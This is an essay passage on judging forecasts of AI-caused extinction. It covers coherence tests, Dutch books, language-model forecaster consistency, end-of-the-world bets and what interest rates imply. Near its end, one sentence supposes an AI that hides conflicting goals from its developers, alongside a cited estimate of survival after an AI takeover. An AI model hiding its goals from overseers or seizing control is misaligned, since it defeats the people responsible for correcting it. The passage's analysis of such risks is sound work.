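Combining many forecasts makes it possible to detect much smaller excesses of movement. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than three thousand people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, and found 20% more movement than there should have been. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to do so on others too. After removing very rapid changes, the researchers found that prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount on average. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference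 from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If they do the same with evidence about AI, their credences may move too much after a minor product release and too little after a breakthrough.

Forecasts of a date are harder to test. Daniel Kokotajlo's medians for advanced AI moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, but that reversal alone doesn't show inconsistency. Augenblick and Rabin show that repeated swings in a person's expected value for a quantity don't reveal inconsistency unless we also know how uncertain the person is about it. A median is not quite the same as an expected value, but it has no fixed scale either. An analyst could apply the test to the probability Kokotajlo gives to AGI by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, if he published it regularly.

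### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument that credences should obey the rules of probability is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money for the person who accepts it. The argument has four premises.

1. If your credence in an event is 12%, you should regard $12 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, whether you are buying or selling.
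2. If you regard each of several bets as fair, you should regard all of them together as fair.
3. If your credences break the rules of probability, there is a set of bets at your own prices that loses you money in every possible outcome.
4. It is irrational to regard a certain loss as fair.

So it is irrational to have credences that break the rules. According to *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), the premise about certain losses is a theorem that goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti in 1937. The theorem also works in reverse, so nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose credences are coherent.

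For example, someone who assigns a 12% probability to extinction by 2036 and 8% to extinction by 2050 should be willing to buy a ticket for $12 that pays $100 if extinction happens by 2036, and sell a ticket for $8 that pays $100 if it happens by 2050.

| Outcome | Ticket on 2036, bought for $12 | Ticket on 2050, sold for $8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by the end of 2036 | Gains $88 | Loses $92 | Loses $4 |
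| Extinction between 2037 and 2050 | Loses $12 | Loses $92 | Loses $104 |
| No extinction by the end of 2050 | Loses $12 | Gains $8 | Loses $4 |

One objection is that nobody could collect on these tickets if humanity died out. Even with ordinary events, people refuse fair bets because they dislike risk or distrust the bookmaker, and several large bets can be unwise together even if each is fair alone. Defenders can reply that the bets are imaginary, have small stakes, and only reveal a mistake the person has already made. Whether or not she bets, she is mistaken to value the 2050 ticket less than the 2036 ticket, because it pays whenever the 2036 ticket does and in some other cases too.

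Carlsmith extends the argument to beliefs over time. Suppose a person expects that she would give doom a 20% probability if GPT-6 turned out to be scary smart, so she agrees that in that case she will sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if doom occurs. When she sees the model, her probability jumps to 50%, so she is selling a ticket for $30 that she now values at $50.

### Ranges of credence

Many people have no exact credence. Paul Christiano's advice to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure suggests that he doesn't either. Someone might only be able to say that extinction by 2036 is between 5% and 20% likely. She would buy a $100 ticket for $5 or less and sell one for $20 or more, but at prices in between she might refuse to do either. The Dutch book argument assumes that she has one fair price, so it doesn't show that she needs an exact credence.

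Ranges of probabilities can be tested too. Someone who gives ranges is safe from a guaranteed loss if they can pick one number from each range so that the numbers are coherent together.

| Extinction by 2036 | Extinction by 2050 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20% | 10 to 30% | Passes |
| 5 to 20% | 3 to 10% | Passes, since 7% and 9% would fit, but both ranges are too wide |
| 12 to 20% | 3 to 10% | Fails |

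In the middle row, the probability for 2036 can't be as high as 20%, because the person gives at most 10% to the longer period. The probability for 2050 also can't be as low as 3%, since they give at least 5% to the shorter one. Both ranges should shrink to 5 to 10%. In the bottom row, no probabilities within the two ranges are consistent. This person would pay $12 for a ticket on 2036 and sell one on 2050 for $10, losing at least $2.

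People who give vague answers pass a consistency test more easily. Someone who answers "between 0 and 100%" to every question can't fail, but she also hasn't told anyone what she believes.

### Chains that are too long, and lists that are too long

A set of numbers can pass every test and still mislead because of how the person arrived at it. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which multiplied to about 2% overall. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses this as its main example of how splitting an event into steps can make almost anything look improbable. By the time Yudkowsky wrote it, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%.

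Yudkowsky identifies three errors behind such estimates. When people judge a late step, they fail to assume that all the earlier ones have happened. If Trump had got through four stages, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and his chances at the fifth were better. People also forget that an outcome may be possible without every step on the list. Finally, they prefer moderate probabilities, so each extra step lowers the overall probability. Six steps at 70% each give 12%, but splitting each step in two and still assigning 70% to each gives 1.4%.

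Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected to calling this a fallacy, since multiplying conditional probabilities is correct. One recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, broke questions into steps all the time. The commenters are right about the method, but that doesn't justify the three errors.

Adding probabilities can mislead as well as multiplying them. TFD, in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, points out that someone who lists many separate ways for a disaster to happen, and slightly overestimates the probability of each, will get a total that is far too high. Suppose AI could cause extinction in ten ways, each with a true probability of 1%. Someone who gives each a 4% chance and adds them up gets 40% instead of 10%. TFD notes that people rarely do this sum openly. More often they call the case for doom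 "disjunctive", meaning that there are many routes to it, and leave the listener to overestimate.

The choice between a chain and a list matters for AI because either survival or catastrophe can be treated as the outcome that requires many things to happen. Carlsmith's report multiplies the probabilities of the steps leading to catastrophe. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares agreed that the risk by 2070 was at least 5% but thought that figure was much too low. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the report treats the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when people should ask what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The reviewer thinks Carlsmith's approach may bias everyone's estimates of the risk downwards.

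Estimating the probability of survival as well as extinction can reveal such a bias. Suppose someone lists five steps to extinction, gives each a 60% chance, and gets 8%. She then lists five things that must go right for humanity to survive, gives each 60%, and gets 8% again. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, but hers add up to 16%. At least one estimate is wrong, and she would not have noticed if she had made only one.

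### Testing forecasts before anyone knows the answer

Researchers can test forecasts for coherence before the outcomes are known, so they can use these tests on forecasts that won't resolve for years. Recent work has concentrated on language models, which can answer thousands of related questions in separate sessions without remembering their earlier answers. People remember their earlier answers and can adjust later ones to be consistent with them.

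In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models of that year against ten rules much like those in the first table. A forecaster who says 48% one day and 50% the next isn't badly confused, so an answer failed only if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini failed on more than half of the pairs of an event and its opposite.

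The measure also gives more weight to errors near zero and 100%. Credences of 89% in an event and 1% in its opposite add up to ten points away from 100%, as do credences of 50% and 60%, but the first pair scores more than five times as badly. This makes sense for extinction, because an error of one percentage point matters much more for a credence of 1% than for one of 50%.

The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate on questions whose answers the researchers knew. The most informative rule was multiplying a probability by a conditional probability, as when the probability that AGI arrives is multiplied by the probability of extinction if it does. Consistency on that rule correlated with accuracy at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another, partly because better models do better at both tasks. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve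 by 2028, so that others can compare forecasters before then.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models on share prices. They calculated the largest profit, per dollar staked, that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. In one case, a model gave 40% and 38.33% to two outcomes that could not both happen, but 81.67% to one or the other happening. Betting on the two separate outcomes and against the combined event would guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 20 cents for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2.

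The guaranteed profit averaged 0.7 to 0.8 cents when Andrews and Sarkar asked about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead, whose outcomes nobody could know yet. Irrelevant remarks in the question, such as a non-expert's gut feeling that the probability was about 70%, also made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. But giving it all 14 questions about a stock together almost eliminated its incoherence.

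Kauk's survey of 241 language models on the risk from AI compared answers across models but did not test whether each model's answers were consistent with one another. It found that newer models gave more uniform answers than older ones, but not higher estimates of the risk. A model's answer about extinction could match all the others and still contradict its answers to related questions.

### Repairing an inconsistent set

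When a set of beliefs is inconsistent, the rules show which numbers conflict but not which one is wrong. The person in the earlier example gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2036, a 30% chance of extinction given such AGI, and a 20% chance of extinction from AGI by 2036. She could raise the chance of AGI to 67%, raise the chance of extinction given AGI to 33%, or lower the total to 18%. She might also realise that two percentage points of her total come from AI weaker than AGI, in which case she only needs to relabel the total as extinction from AI of any kind. Each of the first three changes makes the numbers consistent only if any extinction from such AGI would also happen by 2036.

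Someone whose estimates conflict should keep the ones she has the best reasons for. Carlsmith could have lowered his 65% estimate for the arrival of advanced AI, or accepted that he was 92% confident of surviving it. He instead raised his original 5% estimate of the overall risk, because he trusted it less than his reaction to imagining such an AI.

If the person who gave 12% to extinction by 2036 and 8% by 2050 doesn't know which number to change, she can lower the first and raise the second by equal amounts until both are 10%. This would improve her combined Brier score, the squared-error penalty used in forecasting tournaments, whether extinction happened by 2036, between 2037 and 2050, or not by 2050. But equal probabilities imply no risk between 2037 and 2050, which she probably doesn't believe, so she should treat the adjustment only as a starting point.

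Fixing one inconsistency can also create another, so she needs to check the whole set again after each change. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its answers to satisfy a chosen rule. This made its answers more consistent on that rule, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules. Andrews and Sarkar's results suggest a simpler remedy: writing out all the related questions and answering them together.

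Consistency with past estimates matters less. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% should have given herself at most a 1% chance of later putting it at 10%. If she now thinks it is 10%, Carlsmith's advice is to "just say oops" and adopt the number that the evidence now supports, even if she is tempted to choose a lower one to make her old estimate look more reasonable. He also warns against taking hasty numbers too seriously. Someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10^50 and a moment later one in 10^40, but he has only made up two numbers.

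A coherent set of beliefs can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150% can be perfectly coherent. Giving every question a probability of 50% would also satisfy several of Paleka and colleagues' rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the worried group and the sceptics differed about 170-fold on how likely highly capable AI would be to cause a catastrophe by 2100, yet a member of either group could pass all these tests.

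## Whether savings, bets and markets reveal the credence

People who doubt that anyone really expects extinction often point to how worried people behave. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2026) wrote that he had never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He argued that if doomers took their own view seriously, they "obviously would so borrow". Caplan is comparing a person's probabilities with their behavior, whereas a coherence test compares the probabilities with one another.

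### The argument from behaviour

Three premises support the claim "if you believed it, you would act differently".

1. With the credence she claims to have, some other action would serve her better than what she is doing.
2. She can take that action.
3. She does what serves her best.

If all three premises are true and she doesn't take the action, she doesn't have the credence. This is valid, but the first premise usually holds only above some threshold. If an action makes sense only for people who give extinction more than 30%, not taking it shows at most that a person's credence is 30% or lower.

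Saving little for retirement makes sense only if the probability of extinction is very high. Suppose Nora will work for 20 more years and then live only on her savings for 20. Each doubling of her spending is worth the same to her, and extinction, if it happens, comes just as she retires. If s is her probability of reaching retirement, she should save s/(1 + s) of her earnings.

| Chance of extinction before she retires | Share of earnings to save |
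|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 25% | 43% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

An observer could hardly tell the first two rows apart. A person who thinks extinction is as likely as not should still save a third of her income, because she will need the money if she survives. Expecting AGI could also give her a reason to save more now, if she thinks AI will take her job in ten years.

Borrowing has a lower threshold. Suppose Nora can borrow $1,000 for ten years at 8% above inflation, but borrowing is normally worthwhile to her only at 4% or less. She would owe $2,159 at the end, which she values at $1,459 in today's money. If she sees a 10% chance of extinction before the loan is due, its expected cost is $1,313, which is still more than the $1,000 she would receive, so she should refuse. The loan would be worthwhile only if she put the chance of extinction within ten years above 31%. At 5%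 interest the threshold falls to 9%, so someone with a credence of 10% might take a slightly larger mortgage but would have no reason to borrow massively.

Caplan's point is much stronger against people who think extinction is nearly certain within a few years. Even they may not be able to borrow much, because lenders want collateral or a steady income and repayments usually start within weeks. Greg Colbourn, who has twice bet on extinction, said banks had refused him a mortgage despite his assets because his income was small and irregular. The third premise can also fail, because many worried people would rather spend money on preventing extinction than on enjoying themselves.

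### Leaving or staying at an AI company

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, noted with approval that Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned. This is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show how likely he thinks extinction is. Someone who objects to AI companies risking other people's lives might resign over a 2% risk. Giving up shares is also a smaller sacrifice for someone who thinks extinction is more likely, because shares are worthless after extinction. To a person who saw a 90% chance of extinction before he could spend the money, the shares would be worth only a tenth of what they would be worth to someone sure of surviving.

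Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks issued similar warnings and stayed. Newport took this as a declaration that they had no interest in stopping, and suspected an ideology in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. But a decision to stay depends on how much difference leaving would make. A safety researcher might put extinction at 10% if she leaves and 9.99% if she stays, which gives her a strong reason to stay. A colleague who thinks his work speeds up the danger could give the same 10% estimate and have a strong reason to leave.

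Marks also wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If he is right, this is the opposite of what the argument from behaviour predicts, since senior people have presumably had the most chances to leave.

The world's low spending on AI safety doesn't show that nobody believes in the risk of extinction, either. Growiec and Prettner calculate that a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to avoid even a small risk of extinction, and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Unlike that planner, real governments and companies can leave the cost to others, so they may spend little even if they believe in the risk.

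### Why winnings are worthless

A writer on Econlib once gave the title of "silliest bet" to a wager that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the earth within ten years, because winning it would mean nothing. Economists call this state-dependent utility, meaning that the value of money to a person depends on which outcome happens.

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if everyone dies by 2036. Let p be Nora's credence in that, and v the value to her of a dollar after extinction, compared with a dollar if humanity survives. The most she should pay for the ticket is:

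$100 × pv / (pv + 1 − p)

For an ordinary event, v is 1, so the price is $100 times her credence. After extinction, v is 0, so the price is zero whether her credence is 1% or 99%.

Prediction markets on extinction have the same defect. A "yes" share pays $1 if humanity is extinct by the deadline, but nobody would be alive to collect. The only financial reason to buy one is to sell it later, so its price depends on what traders expect other traders to pay.

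The price of "yes" can also be higher than the probability traders assign to extinction. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere and the market pays no interest, a "no" share that pays out in ten years is worth at most 68 cents today, even to someone certain of survival. That person would have no reason to bet against "yes" at 32 cents. Traders who all think extinction is impossible could therefore produce any price from zero to 32 cents, and a price near zero could also come from traders who all expect extinction.

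### Paying the pessimist first

In 2012 the economist Garett Jones suggested a way around the problem, which *Betting on bad futures* explains with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice thinks the world will end in a year, and Bob disagrees. Bob pays Alice now, so she can enjoy the money before the year is up. If the world still exists after a year, she pays him back more than he gave her.

Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017, and his *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth, or if a person deliberately used an AGI under their control to end the world.

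That last clause has no financial effect. Caplan pointed out that he couldn't collect if the world ended, whatever the cause, and said he would have accepted the same odds for every cause. Financially, the bet is therefore on extinction from any cause by 2030.

Whether the bet suits Yudkowsky depends on his credence in extinction and on how much he prefers money now to money later. If D is the payment now, R the repayment, T the number of years between them and r his yearly discount rate above inflation, he gains on average if his credence is above:

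1 − (D/R) × (1 + r)^T

With no discounting, the bet suits Yudkowsky if he puts the probability of extinction above 1 − 100/200, or 50%. At a 5% real interest rate, $100 grows to about $189 over the 13 years. He could invest the $100 and be $11 short of the $200 he would owe in 2030, so the threshold falls to about 6%. At 5.5%, he would break even with no risk of extinction. Caplan therefore described the bet as primarily about whether real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, with his own side betting that they would.

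Caplan made a second bet with Colbourn in April 2026. He paid $250, and Colbourn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by the same date. Caplan called this a much better deal for him because he would double his money in under four years.

| Yearly discount rate, above inflation | Threshold for the 2017 bet | Threshold for the 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
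| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | None | 29% |
| 20% | None | 2% |

The bottom rows matter because many people without cheap credit would pay 10 or 20% for a loan. But if Colbourn could borrow at 5% and accepted the bet for the money, he must have put the probability of extinction before 2030 at 40% or more. If Caplan could earn 5% elsewhere and was sure of repayment, offering these terms made sense for him only if his credence was below 40%. His credence is far lower than that, since he scoffs at the idea.

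Neither pessimist seems to have bet mainly for the money. Yudkowsky insisted that Caplan's announcement of the bet say that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to keep the world from being destroyed. The statement was partly a joke, and a person might easily pay $100 to make it.

Colbourn's reasons are clearer from an earlier, larger bet. In 2024 his opponent sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, and Colbourn promised €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. He thought there was about a 50% chance he would never have to pay, which is the break-even credence with no discounting. But he also said his main goal was to make doom less likely, that PauseAI needed the money early, and that he wanted to show he was serious. Someone with those goals could accept the bet with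 a credence well below 50%, so his own statement is a better guide to his credence than the bet is.

### Bets that survivors can settle

Bets on the economic effects of AI avoid most of these difficulties. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records one made that August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier. The odds imply a 20% probability that this will happen.

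Even here, the value of money depends on the outcome. In an economy growing that fast, people who bet on explosive growth might already be rich when they win. If a dollar would then be worth half as much to them, they should take the bet only if they think the probability of explosive growth is above 33%. The agreement sends MacAskill's winnings to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, and in such a world he might value that donation more or less than cash.

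The 20% also isn't a credence in extinction, and the bet is better evidence about timelines than about danger. A person could expect explosive growth and think it harmless, or expect AI to kill everyone before growth reached 15%.

Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that covers disaster as well as rapid growth. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. At face value, Karnofsky needs a credence above one in six that one or the other will happen to expect a profit. But the bet is void if either man dies before it is settled, so the odds reflect catastrophes that both survive, not extinction.

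### Why expecting extinction should raise interest rates

How much people save and lend affects interest rates. In a January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected advanced AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either advanced AI was far off or the markets were badly wrong about it.

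Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), sets out the theory for two kinds of AI, one that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year and one that causes human extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or kill them, and those who expect to be richer also have more reason to borrow. In both cases, borrowers must offer more interest to attract lenders.

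The standard equation for this is the Ramsey rule. Chow and colleagues count the risk of extinction as part of people's impatience, but it is easier to follow if we write it separately:

r = ρ + h + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, h is the yearly hazard rate of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With σ at 1, impatience at 1%, growth at 1% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 2%. If everyone were sure of 30% growth, the interest rate would be 31%.

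A moderate risk of extinction has a much smaller effect. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years would raise the interest rate from 2% to about 3%. The table shows how much different credences would add to the yearly return on a government bond that makes one payment at the end of its term.

| Chance of extinction before the bond pays | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
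|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using professional forecasts from 89 countries and inflation-protected bonds. When forecasters raised their estimate of long-run growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in rates.

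Their evidence on mortality comes from studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more when a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. In another experiment there, people invested more in crops and livestock after learning that they had underestimated how long they were likely to live. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the claim that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. They don't show that people respond the same way to a warning about extinction, which is less certain than a genetic test and also affects their heirs.

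### Who could trade on it

A market price reflects what traders know only if someone can profit by correcting it. An investor who expects extinction, and thinks others haven't noticed, can bet that long-term bonds will fall in price. If the yield on a 30-year bond rises from 3% to 4%, the price drops by about a quarter. But she profits only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the money. If they stay calm until the last day, she makes nothing and loses what she paid each year to maintain the trade.

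Worried people can also save less, but they own only a small part of the world's wealth. If people with 1% of it expect extinction and the rest don't, interest rates will hardly change. At best, bond prices reflect investors' beliefs weighted by wealth, so they are weak evidence of what AI researchers think.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. The blog Strange Loop Canon discusses a question from the economist Tyler Cowen: why don't people who expect AI to end the world trade on that belief? One common reply is that they did, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and got rich. Buying those shares fits a short timeline, but they pay off only if people survive. Chow and colleagues add that the company that builds advanced AI may not be publicly traded, that a government might seize its profits, and that higher interest rates could lower share prices even while profits grow.

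High prices for AI shares might even reflect fear. *Hedging the Singularity*, by the Federal Reserve economist Andrew Chen (2026), presents a model in which investors pay extra for these shares as insurance against AI taking away their livelihoods. AI agents wrote all of the paper except its preface. The insurance covers people who live through the change, so it too leaves out extinction.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

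Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US bond yields around 15 major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Under the simple theory, yields should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth or extinction. Instead, the median change for most bonds was a fall of more than 0.1 percentage points, and yields were still lower 15 trading days later. Some Metaculus forecasts shifted to earlier dates around the same releases, so disappointment with the technology is not an obvious explanation.

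Andrews and Farboodi also show that we cannot use bond prices to distinguish "doom" from "bliss", their name for growth so fast that nobody is short of anything. An extra dollar is worthless in both cases, so a 10% chance of extinction would have the same effect on yields as a 10% chance of unlimited wealth.

In their model, the average release lowered either the combined yearly chance of doom or bliss, by about 0.2 percentage points, or expected growth. A lower chance of doom or bliss can't easily explain the whole pattern. Fifteen such falls would lower the yearly chance by about three points, unless other news reversed some of them. According to Chow and colleagues, the entire ten-year real yield in the United States was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, so in the simple model the chance was too low to fall that far. Lower growth expectations or unrelated news probably explain some of the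 fall in yields.

Other recent work questions whether rapid growth would raise interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) modelled households competing to own a share of future AI labour and found one-year rates of 10 to 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. A year later he found the opposite with a different model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the risk-free rate falls almost to zero. If AI growth can lower rates, it could offset a rise caused by fear of extinction, and a low yield would then be weak evidence that investors expect neither rapid growth nor extinction.

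Yields have risen since the 2023 essay. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported in August that US 30-year real yields were around 3%, close to their highest in 18 years. Robertson linked the rise to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies, an explanation that doesn't require anyone to expect extinction. A Reuters columnist cited Barclays research pointing to rising productivity and the cost of investment. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows real interest rates jumping after new US tariffs and after the start of the war between the United States and Iran. In January 2000, when investors were excited about the internet, the ten-year real yield was higher still, at 4.41% according to Real Investment Advice.

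A 3% yield puts a rough ceiling on the extinction risk that investors expect. If the whole yield were compensation for that risk, it would imply a 59% chance of extinction within 30 years. If impatience and ordinary growth account for one point of the three, the figure falls to about 45%, and any expectation of bliss lowers it further. The ceiling is only rough because investors who are unsure about the future may save more as a precaution, which pushes yields down.

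### What each kind of behaviour implies

| Behaviour | Limit on the credence in extinction | What the limit assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a third of income for retirement | At most about 50% before retirement | Nora's circumstances, with no other reason to save |
| Refusing a ten-year loan at 8% above inflation | At most 31% within ten years | Could get the loan, discounts at 4%, and wants the money only for herself |
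| Staying at an AI company, or leaving | None | |
| Taking Caplan's 2017 terms | At least 6% by 2030 | Discounts at 5% and bets for the money |
| Taking Caplan's 2026 terms | At least 40% by 2030 | The same |
| Trading at any price in an extinction market | None | |
| Lending for 30 years at 3% above inflation | At most 59% within 30 years, for investors as a group | The Ramsey rule, with no precautionary saving |

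Someone who gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance can save for retirement, refuse the expensive loan, turn down Caplan's 2026 offer and keep a job at Anthropic without contradicting that belief. Critics who take such behaviour as proof of insincerity are treating a 10% chance as a certainty. The same behaviour does need explaining in someone who claims a 90% chance by 2030, and the first explanation to check is that nobody would lend them the money.

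## Forecasts of near-certain, near-zero or imminent extinction

Some people put the risk far above 90%, and others put it close to zero. In September 2026 Axios reported that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put p(doom) at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, said that any figure is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Neither remark comes with a date. Extreme probabilities commit a speaker to much more than moderate ones do, as does a high probability with a short deadline.

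### What 99.99% requires

Odds show more clearly than percentages how extreme a probability is. The odds on an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 90% is 9 to 1, 99% is 99 to 1, and 99.99% is 9,999 to 1. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, while going from 99% to 99.99% multiplies them by 101, even though the percentage rises by less than one point.

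If doom means extinction, Yampolskiy's 99.99% leaves a total chance of one in 10,000 for all the ways people might survive. People might never build superintelligence, perhaps because governments ban it permanently. Researchers might learn to align it. A superintelligence might also take control but have some slight reason to leave people alive, which is why Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research puts the chance of extinction after an AI takeover at only about 25%. Someone who thinks there is just a 1% chance that Greenblatt's estimate is right must put the chance of survival at 0.75% or more, at least 75 times what Yampolskiy's figure allows.

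The usual argument for near-certainty is meant to rule out all these routes at once. People would have to keep control of ever more capable machines for as long as such machines exist, and a single failure could be final. Over an indefinite period, even a modest risk adds up. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, the probability of extinction reaches 99.99% after about 920 years. Reaching 99.99% within a century would require an average rate of about 9% a year. Either way, the argument assumes that the danger never falls to almost nothing, which rules out a permanent ban or a safe superintelligence that prevents anyone from building a dangerous one.

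To justify near-certainty, an argument for extinction also has to be almost certainly free of mistakes. Suppose someone has an argument that, if correct, makes extinction certain. She thinks there is a 2% chance that it contains an error, and without the argument she would put the probability of extinction at 50%. Her credence should then be 99%. To reach 99.99%, she would have to put the chance of an error at one in 5,000, and few arguments about the distant future justify that much confidence.

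### What a near-zero figure requires

Possible mistakes matter just as much for near-zero forecasts. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that the chance of error in a risk assessment "often dominates in low-probability, high-consequence risks". If an argument puts the probability of extinction at one in a million, but there is a 2% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is actually 5%, the overall probability is about 0.1%, a thousand times the argument's estimate.

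LeCun's comparison ranks extinction from AI as less likely than a nuclear holocaust but gives no probability for either, so the AI risk it implies depends on how likely he thinks nuclear war is. A nuclear holocaust could also leave survivors. His remark would be consistent with a 5% chance of such a war by 2100 and a 0.5% chance of extinction from AI. If he meant extinction in both cases, he disagrees with most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Among those who gave an answer above zero, the median was about 1% for extinction from AI by 2100 and about 0.1% for extinction from nuclear war.

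Toby Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes over the next century at about one in 10,000. Anyone who accepts that estimate and thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid strike to cause human extinction must put the risk from AI below one in 10,000. If they also give AGI a 90% chance of arriving within the century, their probability that AGI kills everyone if it arrives must be below one in 9,000.

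A chain of unlikely steps can produce a number that small. AI would have to acquire goals that conflict with human survival, its developers would have to fail to notice or correct them, and it would have to be capable of killing everyone. If each step has a 4% chance, given the ones before it, the result is about one in 16,000. But the steps affect one another. An AI that has hidden its goals from its developers is probably very capable, so the last step may be much likelier than 4%. At 50%, the result is one in 1,250. The chain also covers only one route to extinction. A group using AI to design a pathogen would be another, with its own steps, and the combined probability of all routes has to stay under the limit.

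People have good grounds for thinking that an asteroid is very unlikely to cause human extinction. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain, astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones from them. Data from nuclear weapons tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has similar data for AI, so it is hard to be sure that the risk from AI is smaller than one in 10,000, though the lack of data doesn't mean that the risk is large.

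### Answers of exactly zero

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that seven of the 163 people in the tournament who estimated the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 answered exactly zero. Six of the seven were superforecasters. Five people, all superforecasters, gave zero as the probability of extinction from any cause.

No evidence could change the mind of a forecaster who literally meant zero. New evidence multiplies the odds, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so the forecast would stay at zero even as an AI killed most of humanity. Grilo called the zeros nonsensical and left them out of his averages. He supposed that the forecasters meant "astronomically low", which is surely right. But leaving the zeros out treats those forecasters as if they had given no opinion, when they were the most optimistic of all.

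This hardly affects the median, but it greatly affects the geometric mean, which analysts often use for probabilities that vary over many orders of magnitude. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of all n answers, so a single zero makes it zero. Without the zeros, Grilo's geometric mean is equivalent to a risk of about 0.43% from 2023 to 2100. If an analyst instead takes the seven zeros, out of 163 answers, to mean the lowest nonzero answer, about one in 100 billion, the figure falls by more than half, to about 0.18%.

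The answers above zero were also very far apart. The middle 90% of them ran from about one in a million to 37%.

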